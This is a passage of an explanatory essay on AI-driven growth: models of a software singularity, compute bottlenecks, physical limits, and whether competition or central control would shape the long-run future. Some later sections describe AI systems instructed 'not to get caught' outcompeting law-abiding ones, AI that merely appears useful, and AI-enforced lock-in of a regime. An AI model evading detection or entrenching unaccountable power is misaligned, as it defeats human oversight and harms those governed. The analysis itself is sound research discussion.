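Most of these models treat improvement as continuous. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy an improved system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and argues that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

In his model, T_n is the length of the nth round of improvement and A_n is the AI's ability after it. He proved that there is a singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

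- The sum T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … is finite.
- A_n eventually exceeds every finite level.

If rounds never get shorter than some minimum length, only a finite number fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so ability is still finite on that date, however large the improvements are. But if rounds shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, even tiny improvements can produce a singularity, as long as they add up without limit.

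In one of Ord's examples, successive rounds of improvement take 1 month, 1/2 a month, 1/3 of a month and so on. Each round multiplies ability by 2^A, where A is the ability at the start of the round. From a starting level of 1, ability rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048. After the fourth round, about two months in, it is a number with 620 digits. There is still no singularity, because the rounds add up to an infinite time and ability is therefore finite at every date.

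In the other example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to ability. All the rounds together take about 101 months, and ability rises without limit, so there is a singularity. But after the first million rounds, which take a little over 13 months, ability has risen by only about 14. Knowing that there is a singularity is therefore very little help in predicting how fast AI improves at any level that could matter in practice.

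Ord also warns against confusing generation time with doubling time. Suppose that each generation takes a year and that successive generations multiply ability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. Average doubling times are then 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and 6 weeks, the same pattern as in Solomonoff's model of ever faster computers. Ability would rise eightfold in the first two years and stay finite forever, but someone who extrapolated the doubling times would expect it to be infinite after two years.

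A round of improvement can take decades if it requires a new method of making chips, but better training takes months, and a change to the software around a model can take seconds. Ord expects the quickest kinds of improvement to run out soon if nothing else changes. Training runs for leading models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Developers could shorten this by training more efficiently or by improving an existing model repeatedly, but nobody knows how much time either method could save.

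### Delays and uncertain dates

A large company has many projects under way at once, so improvements may arrive almost continuously even if each takes months. Li and colleagues modelled this case by assuming that software improves continuously but the AI researchers always run on software that is a fixed time out of date. They proved that in this model any fixed delay, however short, prevents a singularity.

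Growth can still be extremely fast. With an r of 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that was a thousand times better than at the start would be a million times better 6.4 months later, and a trillion times better 6.4 months after that. The proof assumes that every improvement is delayed before it helps research, so it doesn't cover a system in which some improvements help immediately.

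Li and colleagues also studied a model without delays in which breakthroughs arrive at random. With Chan and colleagues' values, and breakthroughs that each double software quality, the average time left before the blow-up is always 4.2 times the expected wait for the next breakthrough. If that wait is 4.5 months, the average is 19 months and the 90% range is about 10 to 32 months. Once the wait falls to one month, the average is 4.2 months and the range is 2.1 to 7.1. The range shrinks in months, but its upper end is always about 3.3 times its lower end, so even someone who knew r exactly could not predict the date precisely until very late.

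Uncertainty about r adds a long tail of late dates for the blow-up. Li and colleagues tried a distribution for r that matches Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1, the median wait is about 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because values of r barely above 1 put the blow-up extremely far away.

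Companies could also slow the loop on purpose, for example by moving AI researchers to safety work. In Li and colleagues' model, moving a constant share of researchers only delays the blow-up. To get exponential growth instead, companies would have to keep raising that share, to 47% by the time software was ten times better than at the start and 85% by the time it was a thousand times better.

### Could a shortage of computing power stop it?

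AI researchers usually test an idea by training a model, which takes a lot of computing power. If a company suddenly had a million extra researchers but no extra chips, most of the researchers might end up waiting to run experiments, because computing power would limit how many could run at once.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. They used the elasticity of substitution σ, which economists also apply to weak links in the wider economy. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, and whether there is an explosion depends on r. If σ is below 1, adding researchers without adding hardware eventually achieves almost nothing. An explosion would then be possible only if discoveries made later ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers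 could have started one unaided, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. In their two models, σ is about 2.6 if research depends on total computing power, but about zero if it depends on the number of experiments near the size of the best current AI models. A σ of zero means that labour can't replace experiments at all. The estimates differ because the leading AI models grew so quickly that an experiment on their scale became more expensive, even though computing power became much cheaper.

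Neither estimate is reliable. The data consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. A later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs. The two figures may rest on different definitions of research. An error in the assumed ratio does no harm if the true ratio was constant, but if the true ratio changed over the years, the estimate near zero could be badly wrong.

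Better software alone wouldn't solve the problem in the model based on large experiments, because it reduces the computing power needed for the experiments and the leading models by the same proportion. Researchers could instead learn to draw conclusions from smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size were just as informative, the same chips could run a thousand times as many. But that would be a one-off gain, so for research to keep accelerating, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from still smaller tests.

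A better algorithm may also be of little use without a larger training run. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small gains in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case, where T is the computing power used for training, A is the quality of the algorithms, and capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further does nothing. Developers may have found algorithms that depend on large training runs only because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different ones.

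Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months. A shortage of computing power would therefore more likely limit AI progress to the pace of chip production than stop it.

### What companies and the economy show so far

AI companies now rely heavily on their own systems. Chan and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures don't measure how much faster the companies' research has become.

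Evidence on speed is weaker because much of it is self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. But when METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report in May, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Direct comparisons are more informative. When Anthropic compared AI with human researchers at making research decisions, its Claude Mythos Preview model did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. AI's judgement seems to be improving, but this doesn't show how much time it saves.

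Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. The index combines many AI tests into one score. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best score rose by 16 points. Its engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% per point. Meeting the 15% threshold would have required about a tenfold gain.

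The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true average may be well below 9%. But the recent rate may be higher than the average. If the whole gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the rate over those eight would have been about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

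The amount of code engineers produce is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. At Anthropic, the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa of METR, giving his own opinion, points out that faster coding can raise code output only so far if other work is a strict bottleneck. If engineers had spent half their time on other work, for example, their code output could at most double. An eightfold rise suggests either that AI also sped up the other work or that much of the extra code added little value.

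Even useful code may do little to speed up software releases. If coding made up 40% of the work behind a software release and the rest went no faster, tripling the speed of coding would raise the number of releases by only about 36%. AI companies might gain more, because they can reorganise their research around their own systems.

Most firms in the wider economy have noticed little effect from AI so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. These figures count against the idea that AI is already transforming production, but they are weak evidence about research inside a few companies. AI could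 become much better at improving algorithms, where it can check its own results quickly, without becoming much more useful in the rest of the economy.

### Telling a lasting acceleration from a temporary one

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come partly in "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one. Progress may speed up for a while, but even if the cost of that process falls to zero, the total cost only halves. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

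Several measurements could help to distinguish a spurt from a lasting acceleration.

| Measurement | Lasting acceleration | Temporary acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly efficiency gains, adjusted for hardware and staff | Keep rising | Rise only while companies add chips or people |
| Research speed-up from each point of AI capability | Stays above the threshold, roughly 15% | Falls back below it |
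| Generation time | Keeps getting shorter | Reaches a minimum |
| Where the gains come from | All essential parts of AI development | A few parts that are easy to check or near their ceiling |
| Size of experiment needed to test an idea | Stays small as the leading models grow | Grows with the leading models |

Companies would have to publish much of this data. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the computing power used to train each model since 2024, and for a breakdown of research spending into staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Ord wants companies to report their generation times. He also warns that some measures of ability can become infinite without AI becoming infinitely capable. For example, the average time between mistakes goes to infinity when a system stops making mistakes on one kind of task.

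Even an observer who saw every improvement would need time to tell acceleration from steady growth. Li and colleagues calculated how much time, allowing a 5% chance of error. Their formula, using Chan and colleagues' values, gives about eight improvements if each one doubles software quality. By then, about 17 of the expected 19 months before the blow-up would have passed. If each improvement were only 5%, the observer would need about 45, and roughly 10 of the expected 17 months would have passed. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can prove that a singularity will follow, because the pattern could change later.

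Experiments could give an earlier answer about bottlenecks. A company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of AI labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If they said that doubling the researchers would achieve little alone but a great deal with more computing power, a software explosion on fixed hardware would be unlikely.

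## How much growth physical limits allow

Even if automated research kept accelerating, physics would stop the acceleration at some point. Energy, heat, distance and the physical resources that computation requires all set limits, and we can estimate most of them without knowing what future machines will look like.

### The energy sum

According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), the world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, 1.7% more than the year before. That is an average of about 1.9×10^13 watts. Earth absorbs about 1.2×10^17 watts of sunlight, by the figures that Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use*, give, or about 6,300 times as much. At a growth rate g, energy use rises by a factor F in

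t = ln(F)/ln(1 + g)

years. For the sunlight that Earth absorbs, ln(F) is 8.75. Growth of 3% a year therefore gets there in 8.75/0.0296, or about 300 years, and growth of 30% in 33.

| Energy use reaches | At 1.7% a year | At 3% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sunlight Earth absorbs | 520 years | 300 years | 33 years |
| The Sun's whole output (4×10^26 watts) | 1,820 years | 1,040 years | 117 years |
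| The output of 100 billion Suns | 3,320 years | 1,890 years | 214 years |

The last row is impossible at any of these rates, because even light needs about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, as the physicist Murphy points out in *Limits to economic growth*. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev calculated that at 1% growth, energy use would reach the Sun's output in 3,200 years. In a passage that *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* quotes, he saw no reason to expect growth to slow much.

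Energy use usually grows more slowly than the economy. Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* reports that energy use has risen sixfold since the annual review first appeared, while the world economy has grown fourteenfold. If the same relation held in an economy growing by 30% a year, energy use would rise by about 20% a year and reach the level in the first row of the table in 49 years instead of 33.

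### Waste heat

On Earth, heat becomes a problem well before energy use reaches that level. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, whether it comes from coal, uranium or fusion, and a planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so the planet warms until the outgoing heat matches the total coming in. If Q is waste heat and S is absorbed sunlight, a surface temperature of T0 rises to

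T = T0·(1 + Q/S)^(1/4)

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Earth's average is now about 288 K, or 15°C. If waste heat equalled absorbed sunlight, it would be about 69°C. At present waste heat hardly matters. It adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from greenhouse gases.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this equation to estimate how long a civilisation's energy use can grow before waste heat makes its planet uninhabitable. Warming of about 6°C might make ecosystems collapse worldwide, and about 42°C could cost the planet its liquid water. They find that an Earth-like planet becomes uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth (around 1800 on Earth) if energy use grows by about 1% a year. Starting from today's energy use, their equation gives about 630 years to reach 6°C of warming at 1% growth, 210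 years at 3%, and 24 years at 30%.

The equation leaves out clouds, ice and much else, but because growth is exponential, the resulting errors barely change the date. If Earth could tolerate only half as much waste heat, growth of 3% a year would reach the limit 23 years sooner.

For the same reason, most remedies would delay the problem only briefly. Solar panels mainly use light that would have warmed the ground anyway, but dark panels also absorb light that Earth would have reflected. By Mullan and Haqq-Misra's estimate, switching entirely to solar power would let people use about three times as much energy before the planet warmed by 12°C. At 3% growth, energy use triples in 37 years. Giant sunshades would help a little more. But even if they blocked all sunlight, about 300 years of 3% growth would produce enough waste heat to keep Earth at its present temperature, and further growth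 would soon overheat it.

The limit applies only to energy used on the planet. A civilisation could move its industry into space and radiate the heat from a much larger area, which is one of three outcomes Balbi and Lingam consider. In the other two, growth ends because energy use levels off or the planet becomes uninhabitable.

### Why space doesn't rescue exponential growth

Space offers vastly more energy and matter, but a civilisation can't reach them fast enough to keep growing exponentially. If it spreads in all directions at a fixed speed v, then after t years it has reached a volume of

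V = (4/3)·π·(v·t)³

This volume grows at 3/t, which is 3% a year after a century, 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.03% after ten thousand. Faster ships enlarge the territory but don't change these percentages, because the speed cancels out. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, conclude that long-run economic growth can be at most polynomial, meaning output rises no faster than some fixed power of time.

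The same formula shows how far exponential expansion could go. For territory to keep growing at an annual rate g, the frontier must speed up as it moves outward, and it reaches the speed of light at a distance of 3/g light years. That distance is 100 light years for 3% growth and 10 light years for 30% growth, which is far enough to reach only the nearest stars. Mullan and Haqq-Misra used population growth of roughly 1% a year and got a radius of about 230 to 330 light years, with perhaps 100,000 Earth-like worlds inside it. People would fill those worlds in 800 to 1,400 years, and growth would then have to slow.

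Sandberg and Manheim also estimate how much average growth the whole galaxy could support. They imagine people turning its entire mass into 4×10^40 human beings, each of whom produces 10^100 dollars' worth of goods a year for 100,000 years. Even these implausibly generous assumptions give average growth of only 0.3% a year. But almost all of that growth could come in the first few centuries, so the low average is no evidence against explosive growth early on.

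### The limits of computing

In a civilisation run by machines, the efficiency of computing could matter as much as the supply of energy. A bit is either 0 or 1, and erasing it leaves the same blank state in both cases. The lost information has to leave the computer as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that the smallest possible amount is

k·T·ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3×10^−21 joules, so a joule can erase at most about 3×10^20 bits.

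Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses this limit to estimate how much more energy-efficient chips could become. If a simple arithmetic operation erases about ten bits, a chip at the limit could do 3×10^19 operations per joule. That is three million times as many as current chips, which do about 10^13, but the present kind of chip could improve only about 200-fold. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle exceed the limit.

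The note, which Forethought describes as rough, adds estimates for software and the number of chips. It measures all three as increases in effective compute, the amount of computing that today's software would need to perform equally well.

| Source of improvement | Possible increase | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 10^12 | Matching the efficiency of human learning gives 10^5, and better data and algorithms than the brain's give another 10^4 to 10^10 |
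| Better chips | about 10^6 | Landauer's limit |
| More chips, powered on Earth | about 10^5 | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold, and solar power supplies 3,000 times as much energy as people use today |
| More chips, powered by the whole Sun | a further 10^9 | Collectors in space |

Multiplying these together gives an increase of about 10^23 on Earth and 10^32 with all the Sun's energy. The software figure is the weakest because it depends on a guess about how much computing it would take to train GPT-6, and on a judgement of how far machines could outdo the brain, which alone is uncertain by a factor of a million.

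The Earth-based figure for chips also leaves out the effect of heat. The waste-heat equation implies that collecting 3,000 times today's energy with black solar panels would warm the planet by about 10°C. Limiting warming to 1°C would cut the energy by a factor of ten and bring the total for Earth closer to 10^22.

That still leaves enormous room for growth. In the example of automated research with r = 1.39, software would become infinitely good after 19 months, and about 15 minutes before that it would have improved by a factor of 10^12. But each round of improvement takes time, which would break the pattern long before then. And if weak links remained elsewhere in the economy, a trillionfold rise in effective compute might raise output by much less.

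### Can value grow without more energy or matter?

All these limits apply to physical things, whereas economic growth is a rise in the value of what people produce. In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani (2025) argue that physical limits do not apply directly to value. A new pill that prevents dementia may take no more energy to make than an old one that does nothing. Television lets millions of people watch a game played on a single court.

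The growth rate of energy use equals population growth plus growth in income per person, minus growth in output per unit of energy. From 1965 to 2020, population grew by 1.54% a year, income per person by 1.73% and output per unit of energy by 1.2%, so energy use grew by about 2.07% a year. If population and energy use had both stayed constant, income per person could still have grown by 1.2% a year, about 70% of its actual pace. But after a thousand years at that rate, each unit of energy would have to support about 150,000 times as much output as it does now.

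Murphy doubts that efficiency can improve nearly that much. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of their energy into motion, and the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit. If lighting improved by 1.2% a year, it would reach that limit within 92 years. After that, growth would have to come from activities that use few resources, such as art, counselling and virtual entertainment.

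Murphy argues that economic growth without more physical resources must also end. Suppose that half of economic activity depends on physical resources when their supply stops growing, and the whole economy still grows tenfold each century. The physical half would shrink to 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would become almost free, even though everyone needs them and nobody can produce more. Murphy finds this absurd, since one rich person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. He concludes that if physical goods can't fall below, say, a quarter of the economy, the economy can only double before growth ends.

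That last step doesn't follow. If food and energy always took half of people's spending, and everything else improved by 2.3% a year, measured growth would be about 1.15% a year and could continue. For growth to stop, food and energy would have to take an ever larger share of spending, until almost nothing was left for the things still improving.

Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, which also determines how much weak links matter. Abbot and Malani put energy's share of output at about 2%. If the supply of energy and the efficiency of its use stayed fixed while everything else became infinitely productive, output could rise about fivefold with σ at 0.3, 50-fold at 0.5, and 125,000-fold at 0.75. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. Their main model sets σ to exactly 1, so its lack of a ceiling is an assumption. They acknowledge the criticism that such models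 violate the laws of thermodynamics.

The waste-heat forecasts have a similar weakness. In the model, waste heat reaches the limit in under a century or never, depending on how fast ideas get harder to find. The model assumes that output keeps growing at its historical rate and that extra energy makes up for any shortfall in technology. With energy's share at 2%, making up for a 1% shortfall takes about 65% more energy, so people would probably accept slower growth instead.

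Land provides the best real-world evidence that growth can continue when a resource is fixed. By Abbot and Malani's figures, the amount of land in use barely changed between 1960 and 2016, while output per unit of land rose about eightfold. However, farmers raised yields partly with fertiliser, and nitrogen use grew by more than 4% a year. They were replacing one physical resource with others, which would be much harder if energy and all materials were limited at once.

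Karnofsky calculates that after 8,200 years of 2% growth, each atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. The exact number of atoms makes little difference. If it were 15 times smaller, because most of the galaxy's mass isn't ordinary matter, growth would reach the same point only about 140 years sooner. The solar system has about 10^57 atoms, according to a passage by Hanson quoted in Vinding's *The future of growth*. Output would reach one of today's world economies per atom in the solar system after about 6,600 years at 2% growth, or 500 years at 30%.

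But no law of physics fixes the value of an atom, and the same atoms can form objects of very different value. Karnofsky replies with an even more generous example, in which the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and one person for every atom in the galaxy enjoys a whole year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would exceed even this after about 9,000 years. (He gives 9,150, because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, likewise thought virtual reality could be enjoyable but was unlikely to provide such extraordinary living standards.

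Karnofsky accepts that this isn't a proof. His better point is that growth probably wouldn't stay at 2% until it reached physical limits, because a civilisation that understood what people value and how to arrange matter to produce it could quickly get close to the best possible arrangement.

Sandberg and Manheim show that value has a maximum in any finite region of space. Such a region can hold only a finite number of distinguishable states, so if people rank those states by value, at least one must rank highest. If current physics is roughly right, this rules out endless growth in value, but it doesn't give a useful date for when growth must end. By their figures, the part of space that people could reach in 100,000 years could store up to 10^134 bits. That allows up to 2^(10^134) possible states, so many that counting states alone wouldn't rule out 2% growth over any period of practical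 interest. The case for an earlier limit therefore depends on judgements about how good life can get.

### How late the limits could take effect

Output therefore cannot grow by a fixed percentage forever, nor can it become infinite. But runaway growth could come very close to its predicted singularity before slowing. On the hyperbolic curve with B = 0.55 and initial growth of 3%, output becomes infinite after about 61 years. If energy use rose in step with output, it would match the sunlight Earth absorbs only about six months before that date, when the economy was 6,300 times its present size. Waste heat would force industry off the planet slightly earlier, and the time it takes to build factories would probably slow growth before either limit did.

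The same limits are compatible with centuries of slow growth or no growth. They allow growth of many orders of magnitude, but a civilisation will achieve it only if research and production can keep expanding and nobody stops them.

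## Would competition or central control win, and for how long?

A steady state or a superorganism lasts only if nobody who wants to keep growing can break away. Some writers think that someone always will and that competition will then determine what kinds of minds fill the future. Others think AI could let a central authority hold power for millions of years.

### Why competition might win

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, warns that evolution may stop producing things we value. In one of his scenarios, brain emulations save effort by renting specialised modules, first for arithmetic, then language, and finally decisions about their own lives. Those who keep doing everything themselves are less efficient and are slowly outcompeted. The result could be a rich and intricate society with no conscious beings in it. In a second scenario, the workers are conscious but never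 play, joke or make art, because these activities no longer help them spread.

Such activities may have evolved partly to advertise hidden qualities, as a peacock's tail does. Bostrom doubts that this would protect them, because minds that copy themselves don't need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly. He doesn't predict either scenario, but he thinks we have no strong reason to rule them out.

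As with Shulman's superorganisms, a competitive advantage takes effect sooner if the economy grows faster. Suppose 1% of all wealth belongs to groups that reinvest everything, and the rest belongs to groups that grow a tenth more slowly because they spend something on enjoying life. If the reinvesting groups grow at 3% a year, they take about 1,600 years to catch up with the spending groups. At 30% a year they take about 200 years, and if their wealth doubles every month they take five and a half years. The spending groups could still be richer than ever. Bostrom would count even that as a disaster, because the reinvesting groups would use up resources that could have supported better lives.

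Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applied similar reasoning to space, where whoever reaches an unclaimed star first can take it. In his model, colonists land, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards new stars. If a colony launches N seeds, and it takes A launches for one to survive the journey, the colony has on average

G = N/A

successors. Suppose G is above 1 at the frontier. Some colonists could then launch earlier or send faster ships, accept fewer survivors, and still pull ahead of the rest. Their descendants would become the new frontier. This continues until G falls to 1, when each colony sacrifices everything it can for speed and leaves a single successor. What the first colonists valued makes no difference, provided that their values varied enough and that the colonies could act independently.

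On his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), Shulman compared "Locusts", colonists who care only about expanding, with "Eudaimonians", who fill star systems with happy lives, and concluded that the Locusts would have only a small advantage. One reason to agree is that launching ships may take very little of a star's energy. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output could send small spacecraft to every star in the galaxy and to other galaxies. Eudaimonians could use that much energy to expand as fast as the Locusts and still have billions of years of starlight left for happy lives.

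A small difference in speed could still decide who gets most of the stars. Suppose the two civilisations start ten light years apart and can fly through each other's territory. If the Locusts are 1% faster, the Eudaimonians arrive first only within a sphere about 500 light years in radius. If the Locusts are 0.01% faster, the radius is about 50,000 light years, half the width of the galaxy. Ships that already travel at nearly the speed of light gain very little speed by using more energy, so Shulman is probably right if both sides have mature technology. Hanson's result is more likely to hold if long journeys at such speeds are too dangerous, because colonists would then have more to gain from better ships.

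### Do designed minds meet the conditions for evolution?

Natural selection can happen without genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for it: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all three. The last column of the table shows how an authority might prevent this.

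| Condition | Why AI systems would meet it | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Companies, armies and individuals want different systems | Exact copies, checked against an original |
| Inheritance | Developers copy old systems or reuse their designs and training data | Very little, since even a new design borrows from old ones |
| Differences in success | Users and developers copy some systems more than others | Rules about which systems anyone may copy |

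Hendrycks imagines that one company tells its AI not to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it tends to do better. Suppose the two kinds are equally common at first and the second produces 5% more copies than the first in each generation. After 100 generations, the second kind makes up more than 99% of all copies. If each generation takes a day, this takes just over three months.

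But the three conditions are too easy to meet to prove much. Web browsers, one of Hendrycks's examples, also vary, inherit code and spread at different rates. They became faster and more secure because users chose the ones that worked best. Selection is more dangerous when people can't see what they are choosing, for instance when an AI only appears useful, or when AI systems design their own successors. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and governments into handing more and more decisions to AI, which would make both situations more common.

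Removing variation could make evolution much weaker, and Bostrom thinks advanced technology could nearly eliminate copying errors. But he doubts that this would be enough, because minds also change as they learn, and new combinations of modules may behave in ways that nobody predicted. Preventing every such change might require banning experiments and reorganisation altogether, and some people would gladly copy themselves without limit from the start. He therefore prefers to change which minds succeed, for example by taxing those that give up everything except work and subsidising those that don't.

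Bostrom thinks only a singleton could do this for long, because a country that did it alone would fall behind its rivals. Hanson (2003) agrees that central control is necessary, writing in an email discussion that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without "unified control over the universe". Hanson (2008) adds that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

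Competition might even produce the central authority that ends it. Bostrom suggests that advanced minds, unlike people, could inspect each other and commit permanently to an alliance. Rival alliances would bargain for members, and some minds that value art and play might join the winning side on good terms. The winning alliance would become a singleton, but only after wasteful and dangerous competition.

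### How AI could keep a goal fixed

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that human-level AI would make it possible to preserve a goal exactly and pursue it for millions of years or longer. MacAskill summarises the method. Suppose that one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It would

- train an AI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal;
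- build police and military machines that obey the constitution and stop anyone from building machines that don't;
- store copies of the AI in many places;
- reload the original from time to time, to check that the working systems haven't changed their goals as they learned.

MacAskill compares the last step to bringing back the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US constitution. The AI would never retire or die, so no human successor would need to share the founders' values.

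Storing the goal is the easiest part. Suppose there are ten copies, each with a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, and machines replace the lost ones every year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in any one year is 10^−20. Over a trillion years, the chance is still only about one in 100 million. A local disaster such as an earthquake or an asteroid strike would therefore hardly matter to a network spread over enough distance.

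Independence is a strong assumption, however, because a war or a hidden flaw in the software could destroy every copy at once. If the chance of such an event is one in a million each year, the goal has only an even chance of lasting 700,000 years, no matter how many copies there are.

The other steps are harder. The founders must give the AI the goal they intend, since exact copying would also preserve a mistake. The AI must then apply old rules to situations the founders never imagined. Someone must also hold enough power to enforce the rules everywhere, and no stronger civilisation can arrive from elsewhere. Two rival countries could instead bind themselves by treaty, but each would need a way to verify that the other's military machines obeyed it.

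MacAskill adds several reasons why control might last after human-level AI. Rulers could live indefinitely, or fill the government and the army with copies of themselves. They could design citizens who approve of the regime, which would remove the need to watch for rebellion. Once people had made nearly every possible discovery, new technology would no longer upset the balance of power.

He also thinks that a regime could start with only a short hold on power. It might use ten secure years to make the next twenty secure, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". This works only if the risk of failure falls quickly enough from one period to the next. As with Bostrom's cycles of collapse, a constant risk in each period would eventually end the regime, even if the periods kept getting longer. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves with every period,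 the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling.

Control could have permanent effects without freezing everything. MacAskill's broader idea is persistent path-dependence, in which an event that could have gone otherwise predictably affects the value of the future for much of civilisation's existence. For example, the outcome of a contest between the United States and China could matter for millions of years even if the winner's government later changed a great deal. He expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, but a more modest claim than predicting that one regime will rule forever.

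### How long states have lasted

The historical record gives little support for permanent control. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, analysed 324 premodern states with statistical methods that biologists use to study death. A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after it formed and then stayed roughly level. Resilience reports that a second database of 291 societies gave similar results. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

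In Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), Scheffer says that the way a state was organised made very little difference to its chances. If so, a well-designed constitution isn't enough to make a government last. (The headline is misleading, since the study is about states, and a civilisation can outlive many of them.)

The evidence on how states end is rough. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes the main database, which Luke Kemp built. In it, the "end" of a state may mean complete collapse, a change of dynasty, or a change of political form, such as Rome's move from republic to empire. The dates come from experts who don't share one definition. An earlier study of 42 ancient empires found that the risk of ending didn't change with age. The claim that states become more fragile as they age is therefore less certain than the fact that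 nearly all of them ended.

Even if the risk levelled off, it could still be substantial. At 0.5% a year, for example, fewer than one state in a hundred would survive the next thousand years. A state would have an even chance of lasting a million years only if the risk were about 7,000 times lower.

AI might lower it that much by removing several causes of failure at once. An AI authority needs no heir, and it could store its founding aims exactly. A singleton would have no neighbours to conquer it. But Scheffer and colleagues also list possible internal causes, including environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality, and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. Removing foreign enemies would not remove these, and a very capable government could still pursue a goal that damaged its own foundations.

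The states that lasted longest may not be good models for lock-in either. According to the University of Exeter, some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but they had to reinvent themselves. A government that can't change its goals couldn't survive that way, so it would need to foresee or withstand the dangers that earlier societies adapted to.

### Control across a galaxy

Distance makes control harder. A message can reach the other side of the Earth in about 0.07 seconds, which would feel like about a minute to a mind running a thousand times faster than ours. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. If a rebellion began at the far edge, the government wouldn't hear of it for that long, and its reply would take as long again. By then the rebels could have used every resource within reach.

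A galactic government would therefore have to put a copy of its constitution, and the machines to enforce it, in every settlement, because it couldn't rule by sending orders. The copies could keep the same goals without communicating, but their decisions might diverge as they dealt with different problems. If a galaxy had 100 billion settled star systems, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking away in any year, about 100 would break away every year.

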